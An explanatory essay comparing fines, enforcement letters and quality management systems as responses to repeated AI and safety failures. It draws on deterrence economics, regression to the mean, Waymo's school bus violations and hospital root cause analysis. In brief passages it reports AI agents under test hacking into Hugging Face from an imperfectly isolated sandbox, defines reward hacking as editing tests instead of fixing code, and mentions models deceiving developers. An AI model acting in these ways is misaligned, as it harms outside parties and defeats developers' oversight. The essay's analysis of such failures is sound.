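# Management systems versus penalties for preventing repeated AI safety failures

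## What is being compared, and how can we tell that a failure has stopped recurring?

When an AI system causes harm, the authorities can punish the company that built it or make the company change its practices. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and a patient ends up in intensive care. A regulator could fine the developer or send it a letter that alleges a violation and demands an explanation. Or it could require the developer to find and remove the cause of the error and show that the remedy works. The developer might also take these corrective steps without being told to. Regulators of factories, aircraft, hospitals and medical devices have faced the same choice for decades. Most of the evidence on which response keeps a failure from recurring comes from those fields, because AI regulation is young and few AI failures have a long record of what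 happened after the response.

### Penalties and management systems

A penalty is a sanction, most familiarly a fine, that a regulator or court imposes for a violation. Researchers distinguish specific deterrence, the effect on the penalized company's later conduct, from general deterrence, the effect on companies that have not been penalized but know they could be. Gray and Scholz (1989), in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, applied this distinction to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety. They measured the effect of an actual inspection on the inspected plant, and separately the effect of the expected chance and size of a penalty on every plant.

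An enforcement letter is a formal notice that alleges a violation or demands answers but imposes no fine. The best-known are the US Food and Drug Administration's warning letters, but AI developers now receive enforcement letters too. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) when they hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. By early August, fifteen state attorneys general had written to OpenAI, as MLex reported in *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they said that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, told it to preserve its records, and called on it to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that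 it could test safely.

A management system is the set of documented routines by which an organisation sets requirements, checks its work, records failures and corrects their causes. A quality management system is one that aims to make products meet their requirements. ISO 9001 is the international standard for quality management systems, and Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have one. Two of the routines matter most after a failure. The first, root cause analysis, is an investigation of the conditions that allowed the immediate fault. In the hospital case, investigators would ask why the tests before release did not include extreme doses and why no pharmacist saw the recommendation. The second, corrective action, is a change meant to remove the cause, followed by a check that it worked. The check is easy to leave out, but without it nobody knows whether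 the investigation found the right cause.

Comparing management systems with penalties mixes two questions. The first is whether the response to a failure works through money or through process, and the second is whether the company chooses the response or an authority compels it.

| | The company chooses | An authority compels |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Voluntary compensation to victims | Fines, damages, surrender of profits |
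| **Process** | ISO 9001 certification, an internal root cause analysis | Consent orders, legal duties such as Article 17 |

A consent order, in the bottom right corner, is a settlement that commits a company to specified changes and that a regulator or court can enforce. It requires a management system under threat of a penalty, so evidence that consent orders work would support both compulsion and process. Authorities often ask for both process changes and penalties. For example, California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, seeking a court order to change the company's practices and the profits it made from them, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

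It is also hard to separate the changes a company chooses to make from those it is compelled to make. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths that they connected with ChatGPT. "We leave it to them for the how," California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told The San Francisco Standard in *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025), but he pointed out that his office could seek fines or even prosecute. OpenAI chose the method for any changes it made after that, but the attorneys general had largely prompted them.

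### How an AI model is made, and where a failure gets in

Developers build the large language models behind chatbots and agents in stages. They first train a model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further on examples of good answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which each attempt receives a score and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Testers then measure what the model can do, try to provoke harmful output, and run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for training or testing. Managers read the results and decide whether to release the model. After release, the developer filters inputs and outputs, monitors the logs and issues updates. A failure can enter at any of these stages. The training text may contain errors. The scoring may favour the wrong behaviour, which leads to reward hacking, where the system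 earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, such as by editing the tests instead of fixing the program. The evaluation may leave out the situation that later matters, or the sandbox may not be fully isolated, as the Associated Press reported of OpenAI's before the attack on Hugging Face. Managers may release a model despite a warning, and the people who monitor the logs may miss one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that even careful testers look for the failures they anticipate, and real use produces others.

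A developer can respond to one failure in very different ways because there are several entry points. A patch blocks the observed failure without changing the process that produced it. In the hospital case, the developer might cap the dose of that one drug. A process change alters how the company trains, tests, approves or monitors its systems in order to prevent a whole class of failures. The same developer might require every new version to pass a test on the doses of all drugs before release. The patch takes an afternoon and may be the right first step, but the next error may involve a different drug, or a newly trained model may lack the fix made to the old one.

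### Same event, same type, same cause

Recurrence means that a failure happens again after a response to it. Whether a later failure counts as a recurrence depends greatly on how the original failure is defined, as a well-documented case from self-driving cars shows.

Waymo runs driverless taxis. American traffic law requires vehicles to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, school officials in Atlanta and in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars driving past such buses, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. On 5 November, Waymo assured Austin's school district that it had updated the software. The district then counted five more violations, according to a complaint in the agency's investigation file. In December, Waymo announced a recall, which was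 a software update for 3,067 vehicles. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus that was picking up children. The car stopped and sent a query to a human remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. There was no crash. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate.

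Had the failure recurred?

In the narrowest sense, a failure recurs when the same event happens again. A car with the same software would have to meet a bus in the same position and pass it in the same way as in one of the autumn recordings. Engineers can check for this by replaying the recorded scene in a simulator, and a patch that passes the replay has prevented recurrence in this sense. The January incident would not necessarily count as evidence against the patch.

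The failure did recur if we count by type of event, because a Waymo car again illegally passed a stopped school bus. The law defines violations by type, regardless of why the car moved, so regulators who count repeat violations are counting repeats of a type, as are parents at the bus stop.

It is harder to establish that two failures share a cause. If faulty software alone produced the autumn violations, the January incident had a different cause, because a human gave a wrong answer. But if a root cause analysis went further back and found that Waymo had never tested the whole chain, including remote assistants, on school buses, the autumn and January violations would share that cause, and the software update would not have fixed it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. One cause can also produce different kinds of violation. If the original defect lay in how the software read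 flashing red lights, it might next appear at a railway crossing, and a count of school bus violations would miss it.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus violations had occurred after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the regulator will ask whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. These are separate questions because a remedy may remove the cause it was aimed at and still leave children facing the same danger from another cause.

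AI failures are also hard to count because thousands of cars, or millions of conversations, can run on the same software, so a single defect may produce many events on the same day. Sidhu and colleagues consider it unsolved whether repeats of one failure should count as one incident or many.

### Why a falling count can mislead

If everyone agrees on what to count and the count falls after a fine or a new management system, the response may have worked, but several other things could have caused the fall.

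Comparing failure counts requires knowing exposure, the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. Austin's schools reported thousands of stop-arm violations in the 2025–26 school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication. Whether human drivers did worse than Waymo's software depends on how often each met a stopped bus, which the figure does not include. Exposure also affects comparisons over time. Waymo told Reuters in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A developer that withdraws a feature or loses half its customers will also see fewer failures without having fixed anything. Dividing by exposure corrects for these differences, for example by measuring violations per encounter with a bus or errors per thousand dose recommendations.

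The number of recorded failures also depends on how they are detected. Austin's school district reviewed its bus-camera footage only after a Waymo car passed a bus in Atlanta, FOX 7 Austin reported in *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, and the count rose because the review found violations that had already happened. With AI systems, much depends on who is looking and how. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires actual harm, whereas California's law on frontier models also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and nobody has been harmed.

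Penalties and management systems can have opposite effects on detection. A company that expects a fine for every failure it records has a reason to record fewer. A new management system makes recording failures part of the staff's job, so the count may well rise in the first year even as the products get safer. Raw counts can therefore make penalties look more effective than they are and management systems less effective. Video from someone else's camera and injuries that require hospital treatment are better evidence than a company's own log.

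The third problem is selection bias. Companies choose whether to seek ISO 9001 certification, and careful companies may be more likely to do so. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 50 are careful and average one failure a year, and 50 are careless and average three. If 40 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones get certified, and certification has no effect, the certified companies will average 1.4 failures a year and the uncertified ones 2.6. A researcher who compares the two groups will find 46% fewer failures among the certified companies, entirely because of which companies sought certification.

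Enforcement has the opposite selection problem, because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that already have safety problems. Michael Toffel explains in ISHN's *Workplace safety inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* that Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, usually inspects after a complaint or a recent accident, so those inspections cannot give an unbiased picture of what inspection does. He and his colleagues instead studied inspections that the agency had assigned at random. Even a good comparison between companies will understate what a fine achieved if the fine also frightened competitors into taking more care, an effect known as general deterrence.

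### Regression to the mean

Inspectors and judges step in after things have gone badly. That timing alone makes almost any response look effective, and the illusion is larger than most people expect.

Imagine 1,000 identical sites. They could be factories, or hospitals that use the same AI system. Each has an average of one incident a year, and the incidents strike at random, independently of one another. The number at a site in a given year then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* incidents is $e^{-1}/k!$. That gives the following picture:

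| Incidents in year 1 | Number of sites | Total incidents in year 1 | Expected incidents in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 0 | 368 |
| 1 | 368 | 368 | 368 |
| 2 | 184 | 368 | 184 |
| 3 or more | 80 | 264 | 80 |

About 80 sites have three or more incidents by chance, though they are no more dangerous than the others. They average 264/80, or about 3.3 incidents each, so a regulator with limited staff would sensibly start with them. The next year they will average one incident each, like all the other sites, which is a fall of about 70% without any intervention. If the regulator had fined all 80 or made them adopt a management system, that measure would appear to have cut incidents by 70%, even if it had no effect. Meanwhile, the 368 sites with no incidents in the first year will rise to an average of one, which could be mistaken for complacency.

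Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Real sites are not identical, and some with bad records are dangerous, so the effect is usually smaller than in the example, though it can still be large. British authorities installed speed cameras partly at places that had recently had many collisions, so before-and-after comparisons at those sites are open to the same error. The RAC Foundation's *The effectiveness of speed cameras* reviews an evaluation of the programme. At 164 urban sites with mobile cameras, collisions that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 51.6% after adjustment for the general trend, but by 17.6% after adjustment for regression to the mean as well. At 52 urban sites with fixed cameras, the corresponding figures were 38.9% and 23.5%.

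The reviewer treats these corrections with caution. The sites were not representative of the programme, and he thinks the analysts probably overestimated the regression. They estimated each site's typical rate as a weighted average of its own recent record and the record of comparable sites, and it is hard to know which sites are comparable. He quotes one analyst: "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it!" A simpler check still supports the general picture. Some areas had figures for the three years before the period that the authorities used to choose the sites. There were 757 serious casualties or collisions at those sites in the earlier years, and the national trend would have reduced the number to about 681 in the selection period. The actual number was 910, so the authorities had chosen these sites on the basis of an unusually bad period.

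A second kind of rebound looks the same in the data but has a different cause. Gray and Scholz followed 6,842 manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 and found that unusually high or low injury rates tended to return toward normal over a few years. They attribute this to managers, who pay more attention to safety after a bad year and less after a good one. Chance would also produce at least some of this pattern. Either way, part of the improvement after a bad year happens without a regulator's help.

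The best protection against mistaking regression to the mean for improvement is a comparison group that had the same bad year. OSHA has run a programme that targets workplaces with injury rates of two to four times the national average, and for many of them it used a lottery to decide which to inspect in a given year, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The workplaces that were not picked regress to the mean as much as those that were, so any remaining difference between the two groups is due to the inspections. In the example above, a regulator that fined 40 of the 80 unlucky sites and left the other 40 alone would see both groups fall to about one incident, and would learn that its fines had no effect. No regulator has yet run such a lottery among AI developers, and it would be hard to run one with only a handful of large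 developers.

### What a clean record can prove

Often the failure does not appear at all after the fix, so there is no count to compare. We must then decide how much observation without a failure is enough to be confident that it has stopped recurring.

Surgeons face this when they report a series of operations without a death, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain the rule of thumb that they should use. If the risk of a failure is *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest risk that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

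$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) A developer that runs its repaired system through 300 tests without a failure has therefore ruled out only failure rates above about 1%. For a chatbot that answers a million questions a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures daily. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a catastrophic injury to a blood vessel. They found that the records were compatible with risks ranging from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the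 size of the series.

The trials have to be independent, and tests of AI systems can easily break this condition. Three hundred rewordings of one question may amount to little more than one trial, because a model that handles the first will probably handle the rest. The tests also have to resemble real use. A clean record on the exact scenario the patch was written for is some evidence that the same event won't recur, but almost no evidence that the type of failure has stopped.

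The rule works for time as well as for trials. A site that averages one incident a year has a 37% chance of a year without one even if nothing changes, as the table shows, and that chance drops to 5% only after three years. So the waiting time depends on how often the failure used to happen. Austin's schools recorded 20 violations by Waymo cars between August 2025 and the recall, FOX 7 Austin reported, or roughly five a month. At that rate, even one month of term without a violation would be very unlikely by chance, so Waymo's months without a citation are fairly good evidence that something improved, if the cars kept meeting buses and the cameras kept running. If an AI failure has happened once, in a system that its developer replaces every few months, the system will be gone long before a period without failures could be good evidence of a fix.

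## When should a fine or a warning letter stop a company from repeating a failure?

The standard account of how penalties deter comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968), he assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. He meant this to cover white-collar violations as well as robbery, so it applies to a company that cuts corners on safety.

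If an offence brings in *Y*, and there is a probability *p* that the offender will have to pay a penalty *f*, the expected value of the offence to the offender is

$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y),$$

where *U* measures how much the offender values a given sum. For a company that cares only about the average outcome (economists call it risk-neutral), this reduces to a simple rule. The violation pays when

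$$Y > p f.$$

Suppose that skipping a safeguard saves a company $10 million, and the regulator has a 10% chance of detecting and penalizing the violation. A $50 million fine would cost the company $5 million on average, leaving it $5 million ahead. The fine must exceed $100 million for skipping the safeguard to lose the company money on average.

The regulator could instead raise the chance of detection. At 20%, a fine just above $50 million would be enough. But inspectors cost money, and a large fine costs little more to impose than a small one, so if offenders are risk-neutral, the best policy in the model is to impose rare, very large fines. One obstacle is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, cap the penalty in their version of the model and suggest interpreting the cap as the offender's wealth.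 If a start-up has $30 million, no fine will deter it from saving $10 million unless the chance of detection is above one in three.

In this model, a fine that the company has already paid does not affect its next decision, so if skipping the safeguard was worth the risk last year, it is worth the risk again this year. Miceli (2012) remarks in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* that the standard theory treats repeat crimes no differently from repeat purchases of a product. A fine deters a company from repeating a violation only if it changes the company's calculation. The company may discover that detection is more likely than it thought, the regulator may start watching it more closely, or the law may set a higher fine for the next violation.

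### What the model takes for granted

Becker's approach requires the company to know that it is violating a rule or taking a risk, the company to be able to prevent the failure, and whoever makes the decision to bear the cost of the penalty. Becker denied that it also requires perfect knowledge or very fast calculation.

Companies do not always know that they are breaking a rule. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that is unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Such a firm never weighs the fine against the gain, because it doesn't know it has a decision to make. With safety failures, the company more often knows the rule but is unsure whether anything will go wrong. Kaplow and Shavell show that the model still works in that case if the company multiplies the fine by the chance of harm as well as the chance of detection. If skipping the safeguard leads to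 harm only one time in five, the fine in the earlier example has to exceed $500 million.

But the company has to estimate the chance of harm itself. If nobody at the developer of the hospital system imagined a tenfold overdose, the developer in effect put that chance at zero, which made the expected fine zero no matter how large the actual fine would be. The prospect of a fine may still persuade a developer to spend more on looking for failures in general, since everyone in the industry knows that products fail in unexpected ways, but it doesn't help the developer decide where to look.

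This problem shrinks after the first failure because the developer now knows that its system can recommend a dangerous dose, and it will take a fine for the next one into account when it plans. But it may still not know the cause. In that case, a fine gives it a strong reason to block high doses and a much weaker reason to find the gap in its testing that will next let through a dangerous combination of drugs.

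If a company cannot prevent a failure, a fine works like a tax. The company can either pay it or stop the failure by withdrawing the product. In many cases, a developer can make a dangerous answer rarer but cannot rule it out. It will then keep improving the system until the next improvement costs more than the fines it would avoid, and accept the failures that remain.

Finally, a fine on a company may not deter the employees who make its decisions. Angelucci and Han, in a paper on corporate crime, treat the firm and its employees as separate parties, each facing their own penalties. A product manager might receive a $200,000 bonus if a system ships on time, while any fine would fall on the shareholders three years later, when the manager may work elsewhere. Skipping a safeguard can then be worth the risk for the manager even when it isn't for the company. The board can correct this by tying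 bonuses to later safety records or by giving a safety team the power to block a release. In that case the fine works only because it pushed the board to change how the company makes decisions.

### When a fine becomes a price

Becker's model implies that a new fine should reduce the conduct it applies to, or at worst have no effect. The best-known counterexample comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often collected their children after the 4 p.m. deadline, forcing a teacher to stay late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals at ten private centres over 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four were the control group. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped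 the fine without explanation.

| Average number of late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled after the fine came in, and they stayed high after it went.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract said nothing about lateness, so parents had to guess what would happen if they came late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. When the owner announced a fine of 10 shekels, they concluded that this was the worst she would do. They still believed this after she withdrew the fine, which would explain why lateness did not fall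 again. The second explanation is that the fine changed a norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy.

Later evidence suggests the result is less general than its fame implies. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) turned the study into a survey and found that fines reduced lateness, but only while they were in place. They asked people recruited on Amazon's MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks, how they would behave in a described situation. People may be less punctual in practice than they say they would be, so the survey does not refute the field experiment. However, in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments*, Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001) found that real drivers also behaved as Becker would expect, running far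 fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught went up.

The Haifa daycare experiment is weak evidence against fines in general, but it is a fair warning about small fines where a company expected something worse. The fine for late parents was tiny next to the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. One explanation for why lateness rose is that paying the fine relieved parents' guilt. This probably matters less for a company, which employs people to compare costs, although an engineer who argues for a safeguard because the law requires it may find the argument harder to win once a colleague can quote the fine for ignoring it. The other explanation, that parents learned from the fine how mild the penalty was, applies well to companies. If a company has feared losing its licence and its first serious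 violation brings a fine of $50,000, it learns that the regulator is more lenient than it feared.

### How a letter without a fine can work

In Becker's terms, an enforcement letter can work only by changing what the company knows or expects, or by imposing some burden other than a fine.

A warning letter can tell a company what a rule requires. The firm with the toxic chemical might stop using it as soon as a regulator explained the rule. Letters should therefore work best on companies that broke a rule out of ignorance and can comply cheaply. A company that has received a letter also can't easily plead ignorance if it breaks the rule again.

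When a regulator publishes a warning letter, customers, insurers and investors can react at once, long before a court could impose a fine. Miceli's review of the research on criminal penalties suggests that stigma adds to the deterrent effect of a first conviction, but that someone who has already lost their good name has less to lose from a second. A company's fifth public letter may likewise hurt it much less than its first.

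A warning letter also threatens escalation. It shows the company that the regulator has noticed it and may be watching. If the letter leads the company in the earlier example to raise its estimate of the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, a fine of just over $20 million will deter it, instead of one of more than $100 million.

All this depends on the company believing the threat, and it has reason to be sceptical. A court case can take years and occupy much of a regulator's staff, so when the violation recurs, the regulator may find it easier to send another letter. Miceli's model excludes threats that the enforcer would not want to carry out when the time came. As in the story of the day-care owner, each letter that leads to nothing is a sign, to other companies as well as the recipient, that the regulator is mild.

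Regulators can make a threat more believable by starting to carry it out. When the state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, they told it to preserve its records, a step lawyers take before a possible lawsuit. California's suit over the same attack gives other developers a reason to take the next such letter seriously.

### Why a company would report its own failure

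AI developers often know about a failure that nobody outside the company has seen, because the evidence is in their own logs. Kaplow and Shavell worked out when a company in this position will come forward. Let *r* be the fine for a violation that the company reports, *s* the fine for one that it hides and the regulator discovers, and *p* the chance of discovery. A company that minimizes its expected costs will report only if

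$$r \le p s.$$

If a company is fined $1 million for a failure it reports and has a 10% chance of being caught when it hides one, the fine for hiding must exceed $10 million to give the company a financial reason to report. With a $5 million fine, hiding a failure would cost $500,000 on average, which is $500,000 less than reporting it.

Kaplow and Shavell show that a regulator can fine companies less for reporting their own violations without weakening deterrence. If a regulator receives no reports, discovers 10% of violations and fines each of those $10 million, a violation costs a company $1 million on average. Suppose the regulator now offers to charge $1 million to any company that reports its own violation. The average cost is unchanged, so the same companies commit the same violations, but the regulator hears about them without spending money to find them. It may also hear early enough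 to limit the damage, as with a toxic spill. For preventing repeat failures, the information is probably worth more than the savings, since nobody outside the company can look for the cause of a failure they have never heard of.

The discount has to be large (90% in this example) when the regulator is unlikely to discover the failure by itself. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small. They also noted that some companies underestimate the chance of discovery, and that others know from their circumstances that discovery is unlikely. If a developer is sure that only its internal logs show the failure, and puts the chance of discovery at 1%, the fine for hiding it would have to exceed $100 million.

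Forgiving every failure that companies report would remove their reason to hide failures, but it would also let them escape punishment for deliberate violations by confessing. Forgiveness makes more sense for honest mistakes, and aviation regulators protect some reports from penalties for roughly that reason. Reduced penalties won't lead a company to report failures it has avoided looking for, so the law may also have to require companies to monitor their systems.

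### Higher penalties for repeat violations

Many laws punish a second violation more heavily than the first. This targets recurrence directly, because the extra penalty falls only on those who repeat the violation.

Economists have found it hard to justify larger fines for repeat offenders. If a fine already reflects the harm, it is unclear why the same harm should bring a larger fine the second time. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, distinguished four cases according to what offenders gain. The best policy could be to raise the fine for repeat offenders in one case and to lower it in another. In the remaining two, the fine should stay the same.

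Miceli reviews several arguments for escalating penalties for repeat offences. The one that fits safety failures best is that a first offence may be an accident. A developer whose system recommends a dangerous dose may have had no warning. If it happens again after an investigation and a promise to fix the problem, carelessness or a deliberate choice becomes a more likely explanation. Another argument is that low first penalties help identify which offenders need larger ones, because a modest fine is enough to deter most, and those who offend again have shown that they gain more from offending. Repeat offenders may also have become better at avoiding detection, although regulators tend to watch them more closely, which weakens this argument.

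Higher penalties for repeat violations can also deter first violations. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* that a company will take more care to avoid a first penalty if the resulting record makes every later one more expensive. This effect can be small. Suppose the fine is $20 million for a first violation and $120 million for a second, and the company has two opportunities to skip the $10 million safeguard, each with a 10% chance of detection. The first time, the expected fine is $2 million, so the company skips the safeguard. If the regulator catches it, the expected fine for skipping the safeguard again is $12 million, so the company complies. The prospect of a record adds only about $800,000 to the expected cost of the first violation, because the company has a 10% chance of losing the $8 million it would otherwise expect to gain from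 the second. These penalties therefore stop a company with a record from repeating the violation, but they do little to prevent the first one, and companies that the regulator has never caught will keep skipping the safeguard.

Leniency for a first offence can also be a mistake. In Miceli's model, some offenders will offend whatever the penalty, and punishing them is costly. A low first penalty is worthwhile only if the savings from punishing them less exceed the harm done by offenders whom a heavy first penalty would have stopped. When a single failure can kill people, that harm easily outweighs the savings, so under the model a heavy penalty from the start is better.

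The law must also define what counts as a repeat. If only the same event counts, a company can avoid the higher fine by patching the fault behind that event. If any failure of the same type counts, the company has a reason to fix anything that might cause one, as Waymo would if every illegal pass of a school bus raised its next fine. Counting by cause would reward companies for removing the cause, but someone has to establish what the cause was, and a company facing a higher fine for a repeated cause has a reason to attribute the failure to a different one.

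Escalation also makes reporting less attractive. In the earlier example, a company would report its failure and pay a $1 million fine if hiding it risked a fine of more than $10 million. Suppose the report also creates a record that adds $2 million to the company's expected future fines. Reporting now costs $3 million. A company caught hiding the failure would get the same record, so the fine for hiding must rise to more than $28 million for the company to still choose to report.

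## How is a management system supposed to stop a failure from returning?

A company can pay a fine without knowing what to change. A management system is meant to identify the needed changes through the corrective-action cycle. People record a failure, contain it, determine how far it extends, find its causes, choose an action, test it, check later that it worked, and look for the same cause elsewhere.

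A hypothetical case illustrates each step. An intensive-care patient needs a drug to keep her blood pressure up, and an infusion pump feeds it into her vein at a steady rate. The pump runs on its battery while porters take her for a scan, and nobody plugs it in when she comes back. Two hours later the battery runs flat, the pump stops and her blood pressure collapses. A nurse finds her just in time. The pump has a low-battery alarm, but nobody heard it.

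### From the bedside to a cause

The cycle starts when someone sees a problem, which they should record so that others can compare it with similar reports. This step fails if, for example, a nurse fears blame or thinks the event isn't worth reporting because the patient recovered. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a guide to investigating failures in hospitals, tells staff to grade an event by the worst outcome that could reasonably have happened. In one of its examples, a heart monitor gave no alarm when a patient's heartbeat became irregular. The patient died, but the missing alarm made no difference because he had a do-not-resuscitate order and the nurses had already seen the problem. The event still gets the top risk score and a full investigation, because the next patient might have no such order and the nurses might not notice the problem.

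Containment makes the patient safe and preserves the evidence. The nurse connects a new pump, and someone locks the old one away without changing its settings. Quality managers call replacing the pump a correction rather than a corrective action, because it deals with this failure but leaves the cause in place. Containment often fails because people mistake it for a solution. A technician might charge the old pump, restore its factory settings, find that the alarm works and send it back to the ward.

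The hospital and the manufacturer then have to decide how far the problem extends and list the pumps and patients at risk. If the hospital checks its 400 pumps, it might find that 60 have their alarm volume set to the minimum. The manufacturer can search more widely. In the guide that its inspectors used until February 2026, the FDA expected device makers to compare complaints with service records, returned products and lawsuits. This step fails when each department looks only at its own data. Staff who handle complaints might blame nine reports of silent alarms on careless wards because they haven't seen the dozen pumps marked "no fault found" in the repair records.

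Investigators should use all this evidence to state what led to what, with support for each statement. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends a team of four to six people who were not involved in the event but interview those who were. The team should start within 72 hours and finish in 30 to 45 days. Investigations that fail usually stop at "the nurse forgot to plug it in". If a well-trained nurse made this mistake in ordinary conditions, another nurse will make it too, so the Foundation doesn't accept human error as a root cause. It also wants hospitals to keep these investigations separate from discipline, because staff who expect punishment will not explain what happened. Hospitals must define separately which acts deserve blame.

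### Three ways to look for causes

The simplest method is to keep asking why, a practice Toyota made famous as the "five whys". For example, why did a patient's blood pressure fall? The patient's pump had stopped. Why did it stop? Its battery was flat. Why did nobody plug it in? Nobody heard the alarm. Why did nobody hear it? A night nurse had turned the volume down three days earlier so that another patient could sleep. Why did that silence a critical alarm? The software applies one volume setting to every sound the pump makes.

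This took five minutes and reached a design fault. But each answer follows only one path. Someone who had asked why the nurse didn't plug in the pump when the patient returned might have found that other equipment was using every socket by the bed. The Foundation dislikes the term "root cause" because it suggests that there is only one.

A fault tree shows several paths at once. The analyst puts the harmful event at the top and works down through the combinations of faults that could produce it. Here, the drug stops without warning if the battery runs flat *and* the warning fails. The warning fails if the volume is too low *or* the speaker is broken *or* nobody is within earshot. Suppose a battery runs flat on one in every 1,000 days of pump use and the warning fails one time in 50. If the two are independent, the probabilities multiply:

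$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{50} = \frac{1}{50{,}000}.$$

A hospital with 200 pumps in constant use, or 73,000 pump-days a year, should expect a battery to run flat and the warning to fail about three times every two years if the two faults are independent. But they may share a cause. At night, fewer nurses are around to notice an unplugged pump, and they are more likely to have turned down the volume. If the warning fails in one in five of the cases where the battery runs flat, the hospital should expect both faults together about 15 times a year. A fault tree can therefore be badly wrong when it treats linked faults as independent, and it can't include a fault that nobody thought of. Device makers often draw fault trees during design, before anything has failed.

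Systems-based methods start from the observation that an accident can happen when every part works as specified, as with the pump in this case, which has no broken component. One such method is Causal Analysis based on System Theory, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Investigators identify everyone whose job includes controlling the hazard, from the nurse to the regulator, and ask what each knew and why their decisions seemed sensible. They might learn that the nurses turn alarms down because the ward has hundreds of trivial ones every shift. The hospital's buyers may have tested the pump in a quiet office, and the manufacturer's complaints staff may have filed silent alarms under "user error", so its engineers never heard of them. The method needs time and access to several organisations, and it can produce a long list of causes without showing which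 matters most.

### Weak and strong actions

Once the team knows the causes, it has to choose what to change. Many safety teams use a ranking that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001 from a similar one for protecting workers. In this ranking, an action is stronger the less it relies on people to remember something.

| Strength | Typical actions | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | Retrain nurses to check the volume and plug in the pump |
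| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, more staff, fewer distractions | Add "pump plugged in" to a checklist for patients returning from scans |
| Stronger | Designs that make the error impossible, simpler processes, standard equipment | Set a minimum volume for critical alarms, or mount pumps on a bracket that charges them automatically |

The table leaves out replacing the pump because that is only a correction, and the new pump has the same software. Retraining is quick and cheap, but it reaches only those who attend, some of whom will leave within the year. A minimum volume protects patients even if their nurses have never heard of the accident, but it takes the longest because the manufacturer must rewrite and test the software. The hospital might sensibly retrain its staff this week and press for the redesign, but it may then stop pressing. To guard against this, the National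 Patient Safety Foundation wants at least one intermediate or stronger action from every investigation.

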